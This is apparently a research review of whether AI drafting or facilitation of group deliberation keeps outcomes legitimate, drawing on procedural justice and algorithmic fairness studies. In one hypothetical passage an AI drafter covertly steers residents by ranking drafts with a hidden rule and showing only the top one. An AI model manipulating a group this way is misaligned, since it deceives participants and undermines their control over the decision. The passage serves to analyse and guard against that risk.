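# Does AI mediation of group deliberation preserve the perceived legitimacy of outcomes?

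## What makes people accept a group decision they dislike

In AI mediation, an AI system gathers group members' views, drafts shared statements or guides their discussion, but does not decide for them. Human chairs, clerks and mediators have long done these jobs, and since the 1970s psychologists have studied what leads people to accept the results. Their research is on procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority or group makes a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. Most of the evidence comes from courtrooms, police stops and workplaces. Some of it applies to AI only by analogy, but the newer experiments with AI are hard to interpret without it.

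Suppose a town council is deciding whether to close a residential street to through traffic, and asks five residents for a joint recommendation. Each types a page of opinion into an AI system much like the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind program that writes a group statement from its members' written views. The system drafts a recommendation to close the street on weekdays but let delivery vans in before ten. Three residents like it, but a man who runs a shop from his ground floor and a woman whose carer comes by car do not. The group votes three to two to send the draft to the council.

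The council can hope that the two losers will think the group reached its recommendation properly and that they ought to accept it, even though they are unlikely to agree with it. This belief is called perceived legitimacy. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes legitimacy as a psychological property of an authority or arrangement that leads people to believe it is appropriate and just, so that they defer to its decisions voluntarily, out of obligation.

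Perceived legitimacy differs from agreement, satisfaction and obedience. The shopkeeper can accept the closure as legitimate and still think it a mistake. The woman might get an exemption for her carer and be content, yet believe that someone had rigged the exercise. Both may obey the closure only because they fear a fine. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews a Californian survey by Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo that shows how much acceptance and obedience can differ. Among people who had dealt with legal authorities, trust in the authority predicted acceptance of the outcome with a standardised coefficient of .46, where zero would mean no relation. The coefficient was .32 for fair treatment and .09 for the fairness of the outcome. For a direct measure of compliance, the three figures were only .12, .06 and .07. Tyler and Huo attribute the difference to fear of punishment, which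 can produce compliance even without legitimacy.

Legitimacy in the moral sense is a separate matter. If an AI system favoured whichever residents write most fluently and nobody noticed, all five might go home convinced that an unfair process had been fair. The council can use the psychological research to predict what the shopkeeper is likely to accept, but, as MacCoun notes, Tyler has been explicit that this research leaves open whether people ought to defer to authorities.

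### Process control and decision control

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this line of research with laboratory experiments on trials. In *Procedural Justice*, a review of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book, Diamond and Zeisel describe the project as an attempt to find out which of two legal traditions better serves justice. The two are the adversary tradition of Britain and America, in which each side presents its own case, and the inquisitorial tradition of continental Europe, in which the court investigates.

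Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control from decision control. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, define process control as the extent to which people can present evidence on their own behalf before the decision. Decision control is the ability to shape the outcome directly. Two neighbours who bargain over a fence have both kinds. If they bring in a mediator, they give up some process control but can still refuse any deal. In an adversarial trial, they still control how their cases are argued, but a judge makes the decision. In a purely inquisitorial trial, they give up both kinds of control.

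The experimenters asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them, and left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" so that familiarity would not influence the answers. A strong majority picked the adversary procedure as the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, though respondents in Asian countries tended to split between the adversary model and mediation. People will apparently let a third party decide as long as they can still make their case. Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, that people want process control because it improves their chances of a good result.

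MacCoun describes a New Jersey program that fits the finding better than the explanation. In the 1980s, the state sent car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to compulsory but non-binding arbitration, expecting this to relieve its courts. Instead, cases took longer. The share of claims settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would once have settled now took the hearing. When asked why, litigants most often said they wanted to "tell my side of the story", which they rated above winning and saving money. The evaluation did not randomly assign cases, so other changes in the courts could explain part of the drop, but the litigants' stated reasons also suggest that the availability of a hearing reduced settlements.

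On the residents' street, the two people who lost each had a vote, which formally gave them some decision control, but the group split three to two and their votes didn't change the outcome. They still had process control, meaning the page each of them wrote and whatever happened to it afterwards. The AI system handled that part.

### Fair rules and signs of standing

Having a say is only one thing that people look for. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a wider set of rules by which people judge a procedure, first for decisions about who gets what. *Organizational Justice*, a handbook chapter on fairness at work, traces the later concept of procedural justice to Leventhal's rules as well as to Thibaut and Walker. There are six:

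- Consistency: the procedure treats everyone alike, and does so every time.
- Bias suppression: whoever runs it has no stake in the result and no fixed view beforehand.
- Accuracy: it rests on good information.
- Correctability: people have some way to get a bad decision changed.
- Representativeness: it takes in the concerns of all the groups that the decision affects.
- Ethicality: it respects basic moral standards, and so does not work by deceit, for instance.

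A resident can check only some of these. The shopkeeper can test accuracy by comparing his page with the draft to see whether his point about customers survived. He can also ask for a change and see what happens. But he cannot tell from a single draft whether the system suppresses its own biases or treats people consistently, because a lean in one direction shows up only across many drafts and groups. He has to trust that it does or rely on someone who has run the tests.

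Allan Lind and Tyler offered a different account of why fair procedures matter. People depend on groups for much that they could not get alone, and in return they give control to others who might neglect or exploit them. So they watch how the group and its authorities treat them, and use the procedure to judge their standing in the group. As Tyler and Sevier (2014) summarise the idea in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, people value fair procedures not only because they lead to truth or a just result, but also because they signal status and inclusion.

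This account explains acceptance mainly by four qualities, which are voice, neutrality, trust and respect. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler puts the first two under the fairness of decision-making and the last two under the fairness of personal treatment. Voice is the chance to state one's view to those deciding and have it considered. Neutrality means that whoever runs the process acts consistently and without bias. Trust is the belief that the person or body in authority has sincere and well-meaning motives. Respect means being treated with courtesy and dignity, which Lind and Tyler thought mattered chiefly as evidence of one's standing in the group.

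MacCoun reports that in a study of injury claims in three American counties, litigants' sense of having been treated with dignity explained more of their satisfaction with the outcome than did the length or cost of the case. As Lind and Tyler would predict, fair treatment matters more when people identify with the group in question. In a survey of union members of different ethnicities, fair treatment was associated with willingness to accept supervisors' decisions for everyone except those who identified strongly with a minority group and only weakly with American society.

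Concern about standing may not be the only reason people care about fair procedures. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* tested the standing account on Salvadorans' views of their government and of a procedure for redressing rights violations, and then on people in the United States. In the Salvadoran models, trust, neutrality and standing affected fairness judgments partly through what people expected to get. A neutral chair therefore reassures people about their likely outcome as well as their status.

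It is unclear how any of this transfers to software. A language model can always be courteous without effort, and it is not one of the shopkeeper's neighbours, so it is hard to see how its good manners could show him that they respect him. He might also take the council's use of a machine to read his page as a sign that it wanted everyone's words handled alike, or that it could not be bothered to send a person. Kees van den Bos and colleagues found that voice affects fairness judgments most when people do not know whether to trust the authority, and much less once they have firm information either way. Few residents will have firm information about the motives behind an AI system, so this older finding suggests that the shopkeeper will look hard for such signs.

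### Voice that cannot change the outcome

The two accounts of voice predict different reactions when people can speak only after a decision has been made. If people want a say only for the influence it gives them, they should see no value in commenting on a settled matter, but they should see some if they also want recognition. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this with 179 undergraduates in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990).

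The experimenter set participants a goal for a task, using one of three procedures. Some participants could give their views before the experimenter fixed the goal. Others heard the goal first and could then give their views, but could no longer change it. The rest simply received the goal. All of them rated how fair the procedure was and how much control they felt they had.

People who never got to speak rated the procedure least fair, those who spoke after the decision rated it fairer, and those who spoke beforehand rated it fairest. Influence cannot explain why speaking after the decision raised ratings, because it was too late to change the outcome. Influence may explain why speaking beforehand raised them further, though people may also find it more respectful to be consulted in good time. Feelings of control accounted for some but not all of the benefit of voice, so the explanations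 based on influence and respect were both partly right.

The experiment involved a work goal in a laboratory, where the stakes were lower than in a decision to close a street and nobody had to face their neighbours the next day. A rating of fairness is also not the same as acceptance. Still, the result has an uncomfortable side, which one of MacCoun's anecdotes illustrates. At a settlement conference, the lawyers had already agreed terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse because she badly wanted a hearing. So the judge dressed as if for a trial and had her give her account from the witness stand of an otherwise empty courtroom. Afterwards she accepted the settlement.

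One can see this as kindness or as a trick. She may well have needed someone in authority to listen, and the terms may have been good. But nothing she said could have changed them, and she probably didn't know that. MacCoun describes the general worry as one of "false consciousness", in which authorities can use the appearance of a fair hearing as an easy way to distract people from unfair results. An AI system makes that appearance even easier to create, because it can thank every resident by name and paraphrase every concern, whether or not any of those concerns reach the council.

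### Voice that makes things worse

A chance to speak can leave people less satisfied than no chance at all, which the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues called the frustration effect. *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979) studied workers whose pay someone else allotted, some of whom could express an opinion about the split. When workers learned that a peer also thought their pay unfair, those who had spoken up without changing the result resented it more than those who had not spoken.

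Expectations probably play a part in this. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having voice makes people expect to get what they want. People who were invited to speak would then be more disappointed when they didn't get it. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's late speakers had no such expectation, since they already knew the goal when they spoke. That may be why speaking did some good even though it couldn't change the goal. This reading fits both experiments, but neither tested it directly.

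Asking people for their views is therefore risky for a convenor, the body that sets up a deliberation and receives its result. It makes people more likely to accept the result when they believe that someone considered what they said. Esaiasson and co-authors at the University of Gothenburg tested this with politicians in a survey experiment and a case study. Politicians won more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, provided that citizens were convinced the politicians had listened. Citizens who did not get the policy they wanted found this hard to believe.

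AI drafting increases both the potential benefit and the risk of inviting people's views, because it leaves a written record. The shopkeeper could not easily prove that nobody at an ordinary meeting took in his point about customers, but he can search an AI-drafted statement for it. If the point is there, with a reason why the group decided otherwise, he has better evidence that he was heard than most meetings provide. If it is missing, and the woman next door noticed too, he is in much the same position as Folger's workers.

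### How much the result itself matters

There is a serious objection to all this, which is that people mostly care whether they won. Swedish political scientists pressed it with a series of twenty-eight experiments. They complained that earlier research had measured the links of a chain without multiplying them together. Call the effect of the actual procedure on how fair people think it is *a*, and the effect of that perceived fairness on acceptance *b*. Winning also makes the procedure look fairer (*c*), and it raises acceptance directly (*d*). Then:

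- total effect of the procedure on acceptance = *a* × *b*
- total effect of winning on acceptance = *d* + (*c* × *b*)

Procedure and outcome can affect perceived fairness equally but differ in how much they affect acceptance. As a hypothetical example, suppose procedure (*a*) and outcome (*c*) each have an effect of 0.3 on perceived fairness, and fairness has a strong effect of 0.5 on acceptance (*b*). Suppose winning also has a direct effect of 0.15 on acceptance (*d*). The procedure then changes acceptance by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while winning changes it by 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.30.

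The real results were similar. In eighteen of the experiments, participants read about a decision such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, whole school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and had to either give it to Doctors Without Borders or keep it for a party. The experiments varied whether the decision was made by direct vote, by representatives or by experts, and how fair each procedure was. Across these twenty-seven experiments, the total effect of winning on acceptance was consistently about twice that of the procedure. Winning also raised perceived fairness in twenty-five of them. Even giving people a direct vote, the most effective change of procedure, had a smaller effect than winning. The last experiment asked 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, and a referendum did not do significantly better than a council decision.

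When a class was going to vote on a question anyway, letting its members discuss it first did not significantly raise their sense of fairness. This smaller finding bears directly on the residents, since an extra say may add little for people who can already vote.

Defenders of procedural justice have several replies, and the one they cite most is the weakest. MacCoun reports a study of federal arbitration in which litigants' decisions to accept an award were tied more closely to how fair they thought the hearing was (.47) than to the size of the award (.20). These were actual decisions with money at stake. But the Swedish researchers say a convenor cannot control perceived fairness, because it depends partly on whether people win.

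Greenberg (1990) comes closer to an answer because the managers controlled how the decision was explained. When a manufacturing company cut pay by 15%, employees stole more. They stole less where managers explained the cut thoroughly and with evident regret than where managers explained the same cut curtly. The study compared whole plants, so local differences could have contributed, but because the outcome was theft, the result is unlikely to reflect employees trying to please an interviewer.

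Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 studies and found that fair procedure makes the most difference when the outcome is bad. An average taken over winners and losers will therefore understate how much procedure matters to the losers. They are the people a convenor needs to worry about, since winners seldom ask how the vote was run. Some recent experiments with AI set out to measure losers' consent, which is the acceptance of a decision by those who wanted a different one.

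A fair process doesn't always make people accept a decision. Linda Skitka and co-workers showed that people who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence thought a conviction unfair even when the trial was scrupulous. In another of Skitka's studies, deeply held moral beliefs influenced people more than procedural fairness did when they judged court or legislative decisions that threatened those beliefs. A good process may well lead the shopkeeper to accept the closure if he merely dislikes it, but probably not if he thinks it is wrong to cut a disabled neighbour off from her carer.

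Fair procedure seems to give a convenor modest influence over whether people accept a decision, mostly among those who lost but have no moral conviction at stake. The Swedish study notes that even when fair procedures do little for a single decision, they may build trust in an authority over the long run. That trust matters to a council that plans to consult its residents again.

### Drafting, facilitating and deciding

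An AI system can enter a deliberation in three roles, and each takes hold of a different kind of control.

When an AI drafts for a group, it turns what members have said into a text they can accept, amend or refuse. Members keep decision control as long as they vote on the text. Their process control depends on whether their views reach the text in a form they recognise, and whether they can have it corrected if not. Leventhal's rules of accuracy, representativeness and correctability apply here, and members can check much of this for themselves.

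When an AI facilitates, members speak in their own words, but the system affects who speaks, for how long and what they respond to. It may summarise, ask questions or prompt a quiet member. The main issues are neutrality and respect, which are harder to check afterwards because the record does not show the questions that the facilitator never asked.

An AI that makes the decision itself removes people's decision control entirely, so it falls outside AI mediation as defined above. Thibaut and Walker's students were willing to hand a decision to a third party if they could still argue their case before it. Whether people will let a machine decide on the same terms depends largely on whether they see it as a trustworthy authority, and it is not obvious whether they should judge the motives of the developer, the council, or whoever wrote the machine's instructions. They also need to know who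 can overturn the decision.

A system sometimes plays a different role from the one the convenor announces. A drafter can steer a group, which means shifting what it decides without any member choosing the shift. Suppose the residents' system had written twenty drafts, ranked them by a rule that nobody on the street had seen, and shown only the first. The five residents would still have voted, three to two, but the system would have chosen the draft they voted on.

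## Choosing which parts of the process to give to an algorithm

A council that wants AI mediation has to decide how much of the work to hand over. It could use software only to sort the residents' pages, or also to write the recommendation, rank the alternatives or settle the matter outright. Most experiments on whether people accept algorithms predate today's language models and concern decisions that algorithms make on their own about people who have no vote. One pair of studies is closer to the residents' case because small groups used an algorithm to settle something among themselves.

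### Sharing out chores by algorithm or by talking

*Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) studied Spliddit, a free website that computes fair ways to share rent, chores, goods or credit. Each member privately enters how much they value or dislike each item, and the site returns a division with mathematical guarantees. For chores, the guarantees are that everyone will regard the workloads as equal and that no other division would suit one person better without making someone else worse off. These guarantees depend on people entering their true preferences and wanting the best deal for themselves. Despite its title, the study falls outside this report's definition of AI mediation because the algorithm made the final decision.

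In the first study, 55 people in groups of two to five used the site to split rent, chores, snacks or prize money. On a seven-point fairness scale, 30% rated their own share 4 or lower, and 36% rated the group's division 4 or lower. The averages were close to 5, and some of the people who chose 4, the midpoint, were undecided rather than aggrieved, but this is still a lot of doubt about a method with a proof of fairness.

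Their reasons were mostly about what is fair and how people had to enter their preferences, and had little to do with errors in the calculation. Many thought that everyone should get the same amount, whatever they had asked for. One participant was pleased to get more than the others but still called it unfair. Some would have given things up for a person with less money or a better reason, but the form gave them no way to say so. Others had trouble turning feelings into numbers. Two people may dislike dusting equally, but if one says she would cook ten times to avoid dusting once, and the other says two times, the first answer skews the division for the whole group. A few tried to manipulate the system and got results they didn't want.

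The second study compared the algorithm with conversation. Lee and Baykal had 103 people in 33 groups divide up the work of preparing a kitchen for an imaginary party and then do it, washing dishes and mopping the floor. Sixteen groups used Spliddit, and seventeen had up to ten minutes to talk. People who had talked rated their own share at 6.0 on average, against 4.8 for those who had used the algorithm. The gap was wider for the group's division as a whole, at 6.0 against 4.0. One participant from a discussion group said they had "kind of got the short end of the stick", but thought the result was fair because they had volunteered.

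The experiment changed several things at once, so this result does not necessarily show a dislike of algorithms. People in the discussion groups had both process control and decision control, because they heard each other's reasons, made offers and could refuse a job. Spliddit's users filled in a form alone and had to accept the result, which left them a little process control and no decision control. A human arbitrator who collected sealed forms and announced the result might have been rated just as badly.

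People who tend to lead groups thought discussion produced a much fairer division than the algorithm did, but people with little influence in groups rated the two about the same. In the first study, 14 of the 55 participants liked having Spliddit as a buffer in awkward conversations, such as those about who had done less work. The woman on the residents' street might likewise find it easier to write privately about why she needs a carer than to explain it to four neighbours.

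### Explaining a result and letting people change it

People may have objected to Spliddit because they didn't understand its results or because they had no power over them. An explanation should help with the first problem, while the second would require a way to change the results. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tried both remedies with 71 people in 23 groups, who used Spliddit to divide food that they could take home.

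Participants first rated the algorithm's division. They then saw a step-by-step account of how the algorithm worked and a table of what everyone had entered and received, and rated the division again. Finally, each person could try other divisions on screen, and the group could discuss the result and change it. The researchers call this last step outcome control, the ability to appeal or modify a decision after it is made.

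The 71 participants' average rating of their own share went from 5.4 at the start to 5.2 after the explanation and 6.0 after the chance to make changes. Their average rating of the whole group's division went from 4.8 to 5.0 to 5.9. The explanation made little difference on average because it pleased some people and annoyed others. One participant had felt sorry for a man who got two unpopular items, then saw from the table how much he had wanted them. But people who had received their first choice often assumed that everyone else had too, and learned from the table that this was wrong.

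A clear explanation can also show people what they object to. This algorithm picked the division with the highest product of everyone's points, which measure how much each person values their share. If one division gives two people 600 and 500 points and another gives them 520 each, the algorithm picks the first, because 600 × 500 = 300,000 is more than 520 × 520 = 270,400. Someone who cares most about equality would pick the second, but can see from the explanation why the algorithm picked the first.

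The chance to change the result helped even though only 22% of the groups did so. Seventeen people said they had tried other divisions and come to think the original might be the best available. Others learned things in the discussion that the numbers had left out, such as one woman's wish for a particular item for her flight. One participant said the process began to feel fairer because "there's people behind the words".

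This is why letting people adjust a result can matter more than explaining it. People who still reject a result after hearing the explanation can't change it, and they now have more specific grounds for complaint. If they can try to change it, they will either improve it or learn directly what prevents the change. When the council tells the shopkeeper how the system weighed five pages of opinion, he can only agree or resent it. If he can also propose deliveries until noon and hear his neighbours' objections, he may still lose, but he will know that his proposal failed because of their objections and not because of a formula.

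The last phase combined the power to make changes with the conversation, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so ratings may have risen partly with familiarity. And people may be easier to satisfy about chocolate and crisps than about their street.

Displaying scores had a side effect that matters for AI mediation: it made people reluctant to depart from them. In one group, a person with a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more. Both were happy with this until a third member pointed out that it would lower the giver's score, and the group did not change the division. Eleven people said they found it hard to go against the numbers.

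The table also led twelve participants to blame any unfairness on whoever had entered the wrong values. One of them said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". This makes a result easier to accept, but it is a poor reason to accept one if a confusing form caused the mistakes, and a convenor could gain undeserved acceptance this way.

### Tasks that seem to need a person

People also judge whether a machine is fit for the task. In September 2016, Lee had 228 Americans read about a decision that affected a worker and was made by either a manager or an algorithm (*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, 2018). Two of the four tasks, assigning maintenance jobs in a factory and scheduling shifts in a café, seemed mechanical. The other two, choosing job applicants and evaluating call-centre staff, seemed to need human skill.

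People rated managers and algorithms about equally fair on the mechanical tasks. For maintenance jobs, managers averaged 6.2 out of 7 and algorithms 5.9. The gap was large for hiring (5.8 against 4.2) and larger still for evaluating staff (6.1 against 3.4). Respondents doubted that software could judge a tone of voice, or notice a good candidate whose CV lacked the right keywords. Lee had predicted that algorithms would seem fairer at the human tasks because they have no favourites. In five experiments on personnel decisions by other researchers, one with 1,654 people in an organisational setting, people assumed that algorithms worked from less accurate information than humans who reached identical decisions.

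Even where the ratings matched, respondents gave different reasons for them. They thought a manager's decision was fair because making it was the manager's job, and an algorithm's decision was fair because it was consistent and unbiased. An AI mediator therefore can't rely on the authority that comes with a position. On the residents' street, any such authority has to come from the council that chose the system or the residents who agreed to use it.

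Reading five residents' pages to find out what matters to them is more like evaluating phone calls than scheduling maintenance, so by the standards of Lee's respondents it is the wrong sort of work for a machine. But they were judging software by what they believed it could do in 2016, when few people had seen a program summarise an argument well. Someone who uses a language model every day may disagree about which tasks suit a machine. The respondents' underlying objection, that a machine shouldn't do work it doesn't understand, is probably less dated than Lee's examples.

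People also seem to expect more of anyone who makes an important decision, and only somewhat more if a computer makes it. In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin surveyed 599 Americans, each of whom rated thirty short descriptions of government decisions on a scale from -100 to +100. About half rated decisions by computer programs and the rest rated decisions by people. The computer programs' decisions about which potholes to fix averaged about 2, while their decisions about parole averaged about -13. Ratings of human decisions also fell as the decisions became more important. Compared with decisions about potholes, decisions about health services were rated 13 points lower when a computer made them and 12 points lower when a person did. For parole, the differences were 14 and 10 points.

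Waldman and Martin also varied where the information came from. Decisions based on people's general online browsing seemed less legitimate than decisions based on information gathered for the purpose, whether a computer or a person made the decision. This gives convenors a reason to let the system use only what members wrote for the deliberation.

### Who has the last word

A convenor may worry that any use of AI will make a decision seem less legitimate, even if people make the final choice. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested this in 2019 with 572 members of a German online panel, who each read one of three accounts of how the European Union might set its budget. In the first, politicians decided alone. In the second, an AI system decided alone. In the third, the system made suggestions that the politicians then passed. Everyone saw the same chart of how the money would be spent.

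Respondents rated AI alone lower than politicians alone on every measure, by between 0.2 and 0.5 points on five-point scales. When politicians had the last word over the AI's suggestions, ratings did not differ detectably from those for politicians alone on how fair the process seemed, how well people thought it would work, or whether they accepted the budget. But respondents rated this mixed arrangement about a quarter of a point lower on whether people like them could take part and influence the decision, a measure on which politicians alone scored only 1.9.

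A later experiment, *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), found much the same. The 1,205 German citizens asked about decisions on where to build wind turbines thought officials who used AI gave citizens slightly less of a say than officials who didn't, but there was no detectable difference in how fair they thought the process was or how good they thought the result was. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security didn't significantly change these findings. Although published in 2026, the study was first submitted in January 2024, so it can't show what people think after several years of everyday AI use.

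Human oversight also raised perceived legitimacy in Waldman and Martin's survey. Algorithmic decisions had an average rating of -26 when the organisation neither told citizens about the program nor oversaw it, -4 when it told them, and 9 when it hired a professional to oversee the decision. Respondents therefore rated supervised algorithms above unaided people, whose decisions averaged -9. Oversight helped most when the stakes were high. Compared with notification alone, it raised ratings by 19 points for parole decisions but had no reliable effect for decisions about potholes.

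The survey probably overstates the benefit of giving notice. Its comparison case stated outright that the organisation gave no notice and had no oversight, which few organisations would announce. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a companion study of business decisions, found that notices and impact statements generally did not make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

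The result for oversight is more troubling. The descriptions gave the overseer no stated power to overturn anything, and the error rate, which ranged from 10% to 50%, was set independently of whether there was an overseer. Respondents still gave higher ratings to a process with an overseer who, for all they knew, never corrected a mistake. A council could therefore make its process look more legitimate by naming an official who does nothing. Oversight makes the process more legitimate in fact only if the official reads the drafts and has the power to stop them.

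### Conflicting results

Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making*, brought together 58 empirical studies from many fields, and the results in this literature conflict. Lünich and colleagues list studies in which people thought algorithms fairer than humans, studies in which they thought them less fair, and studies that found no difference. Results also conflict when humans and algorithms decide together. In one study, people thought the combination handled complex cases more fairly than either did alone, while in another they rated humans alone above the combination. In research on business, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describe a similar split between aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them.

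Lünich and colleagues, citing the 2022 review, infer that people's reactions depend on the context. That is surely true, but it is consistent with almost any pattern of results. The experiments above suggest more specific factors to examine, such as whether people can change the result and whether they think the task requires understanding. The finding about the last word seems most likely to hold today, since it appeared in two experiments on different policies, several years apart. However, it comes from Germans reading about politicians, and a group of neighbours may react differently.

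### From deciding to mediating

Some of these findings should still apply when members keep the vote. Spliddit's users had trouble expressing themselves in the form the algorithm required, and a final vote doesn't solve that problem. If the system reduces the shopkeeper's page to "concerned about trade", the draft may leave out his point about morning deliveries, and his neighbours will vote without considering it.

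Disagreement about what counts as fair should carry over too. Any system that chooses among drafts needs a rule for choosing. Suppose it predicts that the five residents would rate one draft 7, 7, 6, 2 and 2 out of 7, and another 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average, 4.8 against 4.4, but two residents would rate it only 2, while nobody would rate the second below 4. Choosing the draft with the highest average is defensible, and so is choosing the one with the highest minimum rating. The choice between these rules could decide whether the shopkeeper and the woman with the carer end up as losers.

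Scores would probably discourage changes here as well. A resident who sees that a draft has 82% predicted approval may hesitate to propose an amendment, even though she is free to. The convenor can avoid this by leaving the scores out.

Other findings may not apply when people can reject what the system writes. The objection to AI that decides alone is much weaker in that case. In the German experiments, the AI-supported process was also rated slightly lower on whether citizens had a say, but citizens in those scenarios gave no input. Five residents who each write a page have more of a say, and the system might even increase it by ensuring that every page is read. Lee's respondents expected software to miss qualities that are hard to quantify. A drafting system may miss things too, but a resident can compare the draft with what she wrote and object before the vote.

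The advantage of discussion in the chores experiment applies only if the AI system replaces conversation. A group can use both. Members can first write privately, so that quieter people can state their views, and then discuss the draft to hear each other's reasons. The experiments on Spliddit suggest this combination but don't test it for written statements.

One encouraging finding from the food experiment may apply less well to the residents than it seems. The groups in the experiment looked for changes that everyone could agree on, so each person had a real chance to influence the result. The residents vote by majority, so the two who are outvoted may feel they have no such influence. For them, the chance to amend the draft before the vote is likely to matter more than the vote itself. Some people will also object to the AI whatever its role, which affects who agrees to take part.

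### A division of labour

These findings suggest giving the AI system work that is repetitive and easy for members to check, such as sorting contributions and proposing wording. Members should decide what their own contributions mean, what the group is trying to achieve and whether to accept the text. Similarly, some political scientists would let algorithms help governments choose how to pursue goals that people have already set, but think it dangerous to let algorithms set the goals.

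The convenor should take responsibility for whatever no member can check alone, including whether the system treats people consistently and what happens when it makes a mistake. That means naming someone who can halt the process and will answer complaints. But the convenor shouldn't quietly choose the rule for ranking drafts, since members may have strong views on it once they see what it does.

The table applies this division to the residents' deliberation. It is an inference from experiments on simpler tasks, none of which tested the whole arrangement.

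| Task | Main risk to procedural justice | Who should have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question and the limits of the decision | The options leave out what some members want | The convenor, after asking members what is missing |
| Sorting and summarising contributions | The summary drops or distorts someone's point | Each member, for their own contribution |
| Choosing a rule for ranking drafts | A hidden idea of fairness favours some members | The members, before they see any drafts |
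| Drafting and revising the text | Scores or polished wording discourage changes | The members, through amendments and then a vote |
| Checking for bias and errors | Nobody notices, or the overseer has no power to act | A named person with the power to stop the process |
| Deciding what happens to the street | Members think they are deciding when they are only advising | The council, which should say so at the start |

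## Recruiting participants and telling them about the AI

Suppose the council wrote to everyone on the street and only five people agreed to take part. Some of those who declined may have objected to the AI. A survey of whether participants accept the result will miss these people, even though the closure affects them too. They may never regard the group as speaking for them.

### The AI penalty

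Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, measured how people react at this early stage. In February 2025, they surveyed 1,850 members of an online panel, using quotas to match the German adult population by age, gender, region and education. The survey described twelve tasks in an online deliberation, such as selecting participants, summarising contributions, checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and translating. Each respondent read six descriptions, chosen at random. Three attributed the task to AI and three to humans, in otherwise nearly identical words.

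After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in taking part in such a session. They also rated five statements about its quality, including whether they trusted the process and whether people like them would find it hard to be heard. The researchers averaged these five ratings into a score for expected quality. When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower on average and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the AI penalty.

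To see how large these drops are, one can divide them by the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary:

- willingness to take part: 0.30 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 0.15 standard deviations
- expected quality: 0.29 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

Researchers usually call an effect of about 0.2 small. Respondents' interest in deliberation varied far more from person to person than it changed with the mention of AI.

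A small average effect can still leave a convenor with fewer volunteers. When the researchers split the interest scale at its midpoint, 47.4% of answers counted as willing for human-run tasks and 40.0% for AI-run tasks. If real invitations worked the same way, the council would lose about one in six of the people who would otherwise be interested. The real loss could be smaller or larger, because expressing interest in a survey commits respondents to nothing. Each respondent also saw both AI and human versions, so the contrast may have stood out more than it would in a single letter from the council.

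Respondents were especially hesitant about AI that summarises contributions, highlights and maps arguments, or aggregates opinions. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this surprising, since experts tend to see summarising and mapping as AI's most promising contributions, and fact-checking as harder for it. The hesitancy is also a problem for the council, which can fairly safely let AI sort contributions and propose wording if residents check the results. Perhaps people mind less when a machine checks a claim about traffic counts than when it restates what they want. The survey didn't test that explanation, and the comparison of individual tasks was exploratory.

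In the survey, 761 respondents gave at least one AI-run task the lowest or second-lowest interest rating. When asked why, 45% of them mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people. A convenor would need to answer these two objections differently.

### Who stays away

The penalty was small or absent among respondents who saw large benefits and few risks in AI, and among those who thought AI could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour or morals. Attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference to the penalty.

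Perceived risk had the largest influence. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI risk widened the gap in willingness by 0.13 points. For someone average in other respects, this penalty would be about 0.43 points at a risk score one point above the mean and 0.17 at one point below. It would disappear a little more than two points below the mean.

If AI sceptics decline to take part, the remaining participants may no longer resemble the population they are meant to represent. Suppose a council invites 1,000 people, half wary of AI and half comfortable with it, and 47% of each half would join a deliberation run by people. If the use of AI puts off only the wary half, reducing their willingness to 33%, overall willingness falls to 40%, much as in the German survey. The council then has 235 comfortable volunteers and 165 wary ones, so the wary make up 41% of the pool instead of half.

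Whether that matters depends on the question being discussed. If wary and comfortable residents have similar views on delivery vans, the group's recommendation may hardly change. But if small traders tend to distrust AI and depend on morning deliveries, the group will hear too little of their case, and no drafting system can restore arguments that nobody submitted. The bias would be worst when the question is about AI, such as whether the council should use it to assess benefit claims.

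Quotas, the usual remedy, may not fix this. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe the new divide as cutting across education and social background, so a council could recruit the right mix of ages and qualifications and still end up with too few sceptics. To find out, it would have to ask people what they think of AI when it invites them.

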